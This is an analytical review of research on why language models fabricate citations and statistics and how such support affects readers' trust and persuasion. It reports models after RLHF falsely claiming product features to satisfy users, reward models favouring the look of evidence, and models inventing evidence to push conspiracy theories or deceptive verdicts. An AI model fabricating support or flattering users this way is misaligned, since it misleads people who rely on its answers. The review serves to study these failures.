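In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model act as a shop assistant, recommending products to a user who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. They controlled whether the model's information listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or didn't mention it.

One study compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When the product information didn't mention a feature, the model claimed that the cheapest product had it 21% of the time before RLHF and 85% afterwards. When the information listed the feature as absent, false claims rose from 12% to 68%. Most of these claims would count as fabricated support in a recommendation, because they give the user an unsourced reason to buy.

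A model might make such claims because training had confused it about the products. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each claim being true. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's claims and its internal probabilities|

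The index is near 0 if the claims closely follow the probabilities or consistently reverse them, as a liar's might, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely tracked the truth but stopped reporting it. The probability of a multiple-choice answer is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, but confusion alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

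Claims without evidence increased by 55.6% in the shopping test, but by only 9.4% in a broader set of assistant roles and 4.2% on political questions. The trained models and the shopping test came from the same earlier project, which may explain some of the difference. Users were happier with the trained model, and more than 80% of its answers received the highest rating, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have seen an improvement. In experiments, training models to persuade people has also lowered the models' accuracy.

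### Whether raters prefer citations

The training-loop explanation works only if raters or reward models favour answers that appear to have evidence. Reward models respond to other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that they often give long answers high scores whether or not the answers are helpful, and that they can favour bold text and exclamation marks. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that tests reward models separately for undue preference for authority and for concreteness, the qualities that a false citation or figure adds. AI evaluators have also given credit for impossible statistics.

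The evidence on citations is mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that people comparing literature reviews consistently preferred those with more citations, even when the reviews mentioned each source only briefly. But people want literature reviews partly for the list of sources, and a review with more citations may be better in other ways.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated the effect of citations from those of length and content. They analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, people were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose it. A wider variety of sources made them 1.8 points more likely to choose it. Variety helped an answer more with four AI judges than with people. Of these AI judges, the only one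 trained as a reward model penalised large numbers of citations the most, lowering an answer's chances by 12.8 points.

This counts against the idea that people always prefer answers with more citations, but it doesn't refute the training-loop explanation. Every answer in the comparison had at least one citation, so Hou and colleagues could not measure whether people prefer some evidence to none. The raters were also researchers who had access to the sources.

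Naboulsi built a simple preference model based only on the number of citations and how plausible they seemed. It ranked post-trained answers above base-model answers 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both had the same number of citations. This is little evidence of what people like, because the model was trained on answers from base and post-trained models and seems to have learned to tell the two apart.

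### When in training the fabrication appears

Naboulsi's study also compares successive versions of the same models. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final versions. Most of the rise came during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and nobody rates the answers it writes itself. After this stage, the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models. They reached 17 times the base models' odds after training on preferences and did not rise further in the last stage.

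This is a problem for the view that rewards are the main cause. Base models rarely cite at all (one did so in only 5% of its answers), so much of the rise may come from learning to answer like an assistant. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where an honest answer is hardest to give, but it did not. However, the example answers may come from models trained on ratings, so a model that learns to imitate them could pick up a habit that rewards created.

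Pre-training may contribute too. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared which sentences models and people thought needed a citation, including some that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "Citation needed". All but one of the models selected the tagged sentences substantially more often than people did. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this from the many copies of the tag in their training data. Advertisements and product reviews are also full of percentages and scores, so a model could learn to add them without anyone rating its answers.

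### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers' rules discourage fabrication. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells a model to say so when it cannot follow an instruction, and then to follow the rest. A model that is asked for five references but can recall only two should therefore give those two and explain the shortfall. The *Model Spec* also lists expressing uncertainty as a way to reduce the harm from mistakes.

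Some of these rules are easier to override than others. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" in an earlier version of the spec as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. Under the 2025 version's definitions, a user has to override a user-level default explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. A request for a short, confident answer might therefore remove the warning that a figure is a guess.

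According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic says its constitution for Claude covers the "high standards of honesty" it wants the model to hold.

Such documents describe a goal that training may not achieve. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. If a reward model scores an invented citation as highly as a real one, part of the training works against the written rule.

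### Telling the explanations apart

When a user asks for references and the model invents them, compliance is the best explanation. Post-hoc matching explains well why models cite real sources that share words with a claim but do not support it. Rewards could explain the unrequested scores and satisfaction rates in the kettle answer, but so could imitation of product reviews. None of these explanations fits the misattributed numbers in research agents' papers very well, since many of those numbers look like mix-ups between real results.

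Naboulsi points out that separating the effects of compliance from those of rewards requires an experiment that changes the reward during training. Researchers could make three copies of a model after supervised fine-tuning. They would leave one unchanged, train another with a reward model that is given only the text, and train the third with a reward based on checking the support.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a deep-research model trained with a reward of the last kind for its citations. The reward depends partly on the share of cited identifiers that match a document the model retrieved. Another model judges whether the cited text fully supports each claim, partly supports it or doesn't support it. An invented identifier lowers the score, and a real document that doesn't back the claim earns nothing for support.

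The researchers would then ask all three copies the same questions, with and without a request for sources.

| If the main cause is | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Compliance | All three copies invent references when asked, at similar rates, and seldom do so otherwise |
| Rewards for looking well supported | The copy rewarded on text alone invents the most support, even when nobody asks for any |
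| Imitation of training text | The copy with no reward training already adds unrequested figures, and rewarding text alone adds few more |

To test whether a model adds support after reaching a conclusion, researchers could make it begin its answer by recommending the K2 kettle in one run and the K1 in another. If it produces equally impressive figures for both, the figures follow from the recommendation. They could also give it a document with a real boiling time, change that time, and ask again. If the model still recommends the same kettle and cites the new figure as its reason, the boiling time probably did not determine its choice.

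## How citations affect readers' trust

A citation could raise a reader's trust in an answer in two ways. The reader might check the source and find that it supports the claim, or might trust the answer more just because it has a citation. An invented citation can raise trust only in the second way. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by attaching citations unrelated to the answer.

### Relevant and random citations

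Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran this test in March 2024. They had 303 people from an online panel each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some participants, the citations were the top Google results for the answer. For others, the software picked them at random from the citations for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a small number, and hovering over it showed the web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

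The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' age, education, politics and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated:

change in trust = 0.394 (if the answer has a citation) − 0.268 (if the citation is random)

A relevant citation therefore raised trust by about 0.39 points, and a random one by 0.394 − 0.268, or about 0.13 points.

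Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that the increase held even for random citations, but they don't report a test comparing all the answers with random citations to those with none. Based on the spread of the ratings and the group sizes, the gain of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.11. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.08 to 0.34, so the gain is not distinguishable from zero. The true interval is probably wider, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

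The gain in trust from random citations may also be somewhat larger than 0.13, because the two coefficients don't match the averages. Answers with citations scored 0.41 points higher on average than answers without them, but the coefficients give a difference of only 0.28, since 87 of the 197 people who saw citations saw random ones. The analysis may also have labelled some of the people who saw no citations as "random", which would make 0.394 the average effect of both kinds of citation. In that case, random citations would have raised trust by roughly 0.2 points, which is still not clearly different from zero.

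The penalty for random citations is also puzzling. Relevant and random citations looked the same until someone hovered over them, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. If the penalty came only from those answers, their ratings would have to drop by nearly three points. But the average rating where people checked random citations was 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the penalty may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups of participants. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that citations raise trust, and weaker evidence that their relevance matters.

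### Lower trust among people who checked

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Someone who finds an answer implausible may hover over the citation and then give the low rating they would have given anyway. Ding and colleagues lean towards this explanation, since they treat trust as a willingness not to monitor someone. Suspicious people may also check more often and give lower ratings in general.

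Researchers could separate these possibilities by having a random half of the participants open the sources. If checking itself lowers trust, this group should give lower ratings, especially to answers with random citations.

"Checking" a citation only required hovering over it to reveal an address, so a stray mouse movement would have counted. This may partly explain why 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one.

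### A bad link among good ones

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. Li and Aral measured trust on a 7-point scale by averaging five ratings, such as how accurate and how complete the answer seemed.

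References raised trust by 0.091 points, a small effect. The evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because that calculation treats each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled people among the groups, a difference this large appeared by chance about 3% of the time.

They also replaced one reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that references raise trust whether or not they are valid, but the test was mild because they changed only one reference per answer. The result is also compatible with a loss of about 0.05 points, which would cancel half of the gain from having references. The estimate for irrelevant links alone is too imprecise to be useful, because its margin of error of about 0.13 points is larger than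 the entire effect of adding references.

People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. Even if every extra click opened a link, that would be only one link for every three answers. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but those who got a bad link there did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

A visible warning had a stronger effect than references did. Highlighting uncertain statements, in some answers alongside well-supported ones, lowered trust by 0.157 points.

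### Votes for answers with more citations

Search Arena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from March to May 2025. Answers with more citations tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalised scale of citation count would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal rival.

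They then used a model to check whether the cited pages backed the claims in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as citations that supported their claims (0.29). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

This fits the idea that people respond to the presence of citations, but the voters were not randomly assigned answers with more or fewer citations. Longer answers also won more often, and an answer that cites more pages may contain more useful information. The experts in Hou and colleagues' study, who had access to the sources, slightly preferred answers with fewer citations. Search Arena's users had asked the questions themselves, and many probably just wanted a useful answer.

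Readers who trust a chatbot more because it cites sources more often are relying on a weak signal of accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues tested chatbots on news questions, GPT-5 included citations in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro included them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate. Across the six chatbots, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant, though six is too few to rule out a real relationship.

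### How often people open the links

Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the sources cited in AI answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its results. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

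Users were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result when there was an Overview (8% of visits, against 15%) and more likely to stop browsing (26% against 16%). The researchers could match only the first three sources in each Overview, and they collected the pages in April, by which time some Overviews may have changed. The true rate of clicks on cited sources is therefore probably somewhat above 1%. Many people may also have needed only a quick answer that wasn't worth checking.

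People seem to check citations more when they are asked to judge an answer, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Checking rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, but the task should have encouraged checking.

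Users of research tools open more links. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of Asta, an AI tool for finding and summarising papers, clicked on a link in at least 15% of its paper-finding reports. For its written summaries, the click rate was 5.5% for those a model judged good and 3.8% for those it judged poor. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, the poor summaries should have attracted more clicks, so many of these users were probably looking for something to read.

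These rates are compatible with Reeves's figure of one in four ChatGPT users who say they click through, because that figure counts users rather than answers. Someone who opens one source a month can truthfully say they click through. High stakes don't guarantee checking either, since lawyers have cited invented cases in court filings without looking them up.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

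Even if people rarely check, they might still learn from experience which assistants to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. The instructions warned them that the advisor might be wrong.

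In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer to the fifth question.

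| Experiment | Feedback | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a model that had always been wrong. Without it, they relied on both models about equally, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The rates were lower in the third experiment because the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. In the first two experiments, it was one they were unsure about, and around 40% would have switched by chance.

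In the second experiment, when participants initially disagreed with the model on one of the first four questions, the always-right model persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong model 53%. Participants therefore resisted many of the false answers, but this didn't make them warier of the model on the fifth question.

The model's arguments mattered too. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message giving the model's answer, which was always wrong. The message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the model. Factual claims can change people's minds without a citation, but this comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the rest of the conversation.

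Jones and colleagues didn't vary citations, but they labeled appeals to authority, which appeared in about 6% of conversations. People were persuaded less in conversations with these appeals, though the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation. The model may have appealed to authority mainly when someone was already resisting.

The participants in the first three experiments were students who had only five short conversations and got no reward for correct answers. People might learn more over months of use, or when a mistake costs them money. But often no one would tell them the right answer.

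### After people discover an error

Nobody seems to have measured how trust changes after a reader clearly recognises that a citation is invented. Ding and colleagues came closest, finding no significant drop in trust over the three questions after a participant checked a random citation. Li and Aral found a similar result for bad links in the first answer. Many people in both studies may not have noticed the problem, so neither result shows that discovering a fabrication does not reduce trust.

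Jones and colleagues measured the effect of a different kind of failure, wrong answers that participants discovered. In their first experiment, the always-wrong model persuaded 56% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Even after participants had discovered four wrong answers, it persuaded 61% on the fifth question, when they were less sure of themselves.

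A separate experiment with adults from an online panel suggests that trust in AI advisors starts high. In the first conversation, before advisors had a track record, AI models persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Four correct answers in a row raised the models' persuasion rate only modestly, if at all. Invented citations may therefore do less to win over new users than to keep doubtful users from looking further, but no experiment has tested this directly.

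### Stated trust and actual reliance

Most of the evidence on citations comes from ratings, and people don't always act in line with their ratings. After the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong model's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just followed it. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because participants gave the rating after learning the answer to the last question.

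The second experiment avoids this problem because nobody received feedback. Participants correctly judged that the always-right model had made fewer errors (3.0 versus 4.0 on a 7-point scale). They still adopted the two models' answers at almost the same rate, 90% and 89%.

Li and Aral found that people who trusted an answer more spent slightly less time on the page, about 1.1 seconds less for each extra point of trust. At that rate, a gain of 0.09 points from adding references would predict a difference of about a tenth of a second. Trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time spent. Neither their study nor Ding and colleagues' measured whether participants acted on the answers, so how much citations affect people's decisions remains unknown.

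## How numbers and factual claims change readers' minds

A model can make an answer look well supported without citing anything. The claim "The Brenholt K2 heats water 18% faster" has no source, but the figure suggests that somebody timed it. Psychologists studied how such figures affect people long before chatbots existed. More recently, experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured how models' factual claims change opinions.

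### Exact figures and meaningless equations

*Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernández, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people thought others were surer of an estimate when it was more precise. This is a sensible inference about a person, because someone who says that a kettle takes 2 minutes 40 seconds is more likely to have timed it than someone who says "about three minutes". The inference is unreliable for a language model, which can write an exact figure as easily as a vague one.

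Precise numbers don't always persuade people. Zhang and Schwarz found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012) that exact quantities lost their advantage when people had reason to doubt the speaker. Loschelder and colleagues found in *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016) that more exact opening prices in negotiations influenced amateurs more, but too much precision backfired with experts.

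Mathematics can impress people even when it means nothing. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the abstracts of two real research papers. He added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. On average, people rated an abstract more highly when it contained the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. The experiment used only two abstracts and one equation, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

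A similar finding about charts did not replicate. Tal and Wansink reported in *Blinded with Science* (2016) that adding a trivial chart to a text made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) repeated the test four times and found that the text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. It seems unsafe to assume that anything that looks scientific will persuade people.

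### Statistics and stories

Researchers have also compared statistics with *narrative evidence*, or stories about particular people. An early meta-analysis by Allen and Preiss (1997) found that statistics were slightly more persuasive. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) analyzed the outcomes separately and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do.

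How well statistics persuade also depends on the subject. In *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), Freling and colleagues found that statistics influenced people more than stories overall, but stories had more influence when people were emotionally involved, for example because of a serious threat to their health. Many of the questions people ask chatbots involve them emotionally in this way. None of these meta-analyses compares invented statistics with real ones, so they show only that numbers can persuade and roughly when they do.

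### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by language models. Its three experiments tested how well 19 models could change the minds of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and a control group's.

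Each model used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Emphasising facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

The researchers then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation as a measure of information density. Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The correlation across strategies was 0.76, but the interval around it is wide, from 0.05 to 0.99, because there were so few strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies, not the number of claims. A model that emphasises evidence may also organise its argument better, so the claims themselves may not account for all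 of the 0.30 points.

Accuracy often fell where persuasion rose. A model with web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. For the version of GPT-4o from March 2025, the figure was 62% when it emphasised facts and 78% when it used other strategies. Changes in training showed a similar pattern:

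| Change in training | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open-weight models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations (the same models) | No significant change | +4.9 points |

The second row is a deliberate version of what ordinary training may do by accident when raters prefer answers that look well supported.

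The extra persuasion could have come from either false claims or true ones, because the models made many more of both. Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, strategy and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate. Conversations overall averaged 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The selected conversations therefore had roughly 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, and about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

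### When a model had permission to invent evidence

As part of the second experiment, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model emphasising facts in the usual way. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points (p = .006). Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .157).

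This is good evidence that the instruction did not make the model much more persuasive. Judging from the p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1.7 to +0.3 points, so even a half-point gain is unlikely. The result also supports the researchers' view that inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how persuasive a false claim is, because the two versions of the model made false claims at similar rates. Suppose each conversation contained ten claims. An increase of 2.51 percentage points in the share of false claims would then mean one extra false claim in every four conversations. If a true claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion and a false one adds twice as much, the fabricating version would have gained less than 0.1 points, which is too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment also doesn't show that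 invented evidence fails to persuade, because it didn't compare arguments that used invented evidence with arguments that had none.

A second analysis used every condition in the three experiments. In simplified form, it fitted this equation:

change in opinion = a + b × all claims + c × inaccurate claims

If the total number of claims stays the same, one more false claim means one fewer accurate claim. A positive c would therefore mean that false claims persuade more than accurate ones. If c is zero, they persuade equally, and if c cancels out b, false claims add nothing. None of the experiments produced a significantly positive c, which counts against false claims being more persuasive but is compatible with their being equally persuasive.

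*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2024) is a much smaller study that often comes up in discussions of fabricated statistics. Its 33 participants debated GPT-4o-mini and read short written arguments on subjects such as space tourism and drug imports. Each took part in four kinds of debate and read two arguments, for a total of 198 trials. They rated their agreement with each position from one to seven before and after.

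| Type of argument | Average shift towards the argument | Chance of any shift towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 0.78 | 43% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 0.82 | 44% |
| Debate tailored to the person | 0.48 | 34% |
| Mixed debate | 1.15 | 51% |
| Text written by a person | 0.83 | 32% |
| Text written by the model | 0.72 | 46% |

Invented statistics made almost no difference to the debates. The margins of error are about 0.45 on the average shift and 17 percentage points on the chance of a shift, so the study could have missed a real effect in either direction. Some of the statistics were also badly chosen. In one debate, for example, the model tried to persuade a supporter of climate regulation with figures on what the rules would cost companies.

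In the paper's main result, the mixed debate changed minds 51% of the time, compared with 32% for text written by a person. The mixed debate combined invented statistics with personal information, and three copies of the model discussed each reply in private before sending it. The human-written comparison was a short text, not a debate. Any of these differences could have caused the gap. With 33 participants, these rates amount to about 17 people and 11 people.

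### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) also tested the importance of facts, by removing them. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 tried to talk them out of it. In the ordinary version, average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the "No Facts" version, the model still said the theory was false but had to argue without evidence or reasoning. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

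Even the 3.8 points may overstate what the model achieved without facts, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to a model about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

The other changes mattered much less. Belief fell by about the same amount when participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and when the researchers told the model only to inform. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant lowered belief about 79% as much as a whole conversation did.

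These results show that facts and reasoning matter, but the No Facts version reduced specific facts, named sources and logical rebuttals all at once. The researchers acknowledge this. They also did not test false facts.

In one version, the model gave shorter answers, with half as many words and 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief still fell slightly more than in the ordinary version. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points, but the results made a weakening of more than 1.5 points unlikely. When a model answers one person's particular reasons for a belief, a few relevant facts may lower that belief as much as a long list.

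### Expert persuaders and a slower model

The number of claims seems to matter more in political arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), leading models competed with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes, the models were 4.6 points more persuasive.

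The models also wrote much longer replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore limited some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Against these coached debaters, the unrestricted models led by 4.1 points, and the restricted models had no lead (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

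The restriction cut the number of claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, less than in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones. Participants also felt they had learned less and rated the arguments as weaker. However, the restriction also made replies shorter and slower, so the smaller number of claims may not explain the whole drop. A reader who gets a reply every minute and a half has more time to think of objections than one who gets long messages in quick succession.

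Across the 13 groups of people and models, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. The debaters and the models differed in many other ways, so claims may not have caused all of the advantage. Still, after accounting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer find a clear difference between AI and people.

### Opinions, actions and everyday use

Changes in opinion are easier to measure than changes in behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

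Facts helped change opinions but were no better than other strategies at getting people to sign a petition. In the first experiment, a strategy based on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other strategies. The increases in signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy increased signing by 16.2 points, the smallest effect of the eight strategies tested. These results resemble the older finding that statistics change attitudes while stories change intentions.

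The paper also reports no correlation between a model's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation in the first experiment was 0.05 across only 15 conditions, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

Information about what an action achieves may persuade people better than information about the issue. One experiment in the contest with expert persuaders gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, using facts about what donations accomplish, raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control group, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Nobody tested the same model without the facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from them.

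The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

All of these experiments ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt to persuade other participants moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations,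 about ten times as much.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open attempt.

These results are reassuring about a company that secretly steers its users' politics, but less so about fabricated support, which usually appears in an answer to a user's question. Someone who asks which treatment works better is waiting for evidence. However, most such answers are closer in length to the hidden arguments than to a nine-minute debate, so they too probably have smaller effects than those measured in debates.

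### Warning readers

If people believe claims partly because they don't expect a model to mislead them, a warning might help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can instruct them to persuade. The 3,208 Americans in the two experiments then talked with a model that argued against their view of housing policy or another political issue.

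The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference. The absolute effect was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations didn't change opinions much even without the warning.

General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning worked specifically against persuasion. But they did not vary whether the model's claims were true, so they could not tell whether people became better at rejecting false claims or just gave less weight to everything the model said. Giving less weight to everything would be a poor result for someone who needed accurate medical information.

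They also tested only political questions, on which both sides usually have reasonable arguments. A warning about persuasion may help less when someone reads an invented statistic about a kettle, because nothing in the answer looks like an attempt to persuade.

### More persuasive or equally persuasive

One worry is that false support persuades people better than true support does, perhaps because an invented fact can be made to fit the argument exactly. Another is that it persuades them equally well, because they can't tell which is which.

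The best-known evidence that false support makes a false judgment more persuasive comes from *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 1,192 people rated whether news headlines and trivia statements were true, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. Wrong verdicts changed beliefs more when they came with a reason. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

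The second comparison is less convincing than the first. People who already lean towards the truth have more room to move away from it than towards it, so a false explanation could change their beliefs more without being a better argument. The researchers also chose the best explanations from a larger set written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. One example in the paper has its labels reversed, treating "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This may be only a mistake in a table, but if the experiment used the same labels, it counted a true explanation as deceptive.

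Newer studies mostly suggest that false claims are as persuasive as true ones. In the contest with expert persuaders, true and false claims had about the same association with changes in opinion. Participants also rated how strongly they felt their partner had "lied or made things up", and their ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false. The table shows the first three experiments, each of which used a different version of GPT-4o.

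| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing for: rise in belief | Arguing against: false claims | Arguing against: fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 11.8% | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| Accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 4.0% | 11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, the models made far more false claims when arguing for a theory than when arguing against it, and on average they raised and lowered belief by about the same amount. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the model supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the claims were corrected in a second conversation. Corrections also brought average belief below its starting level.

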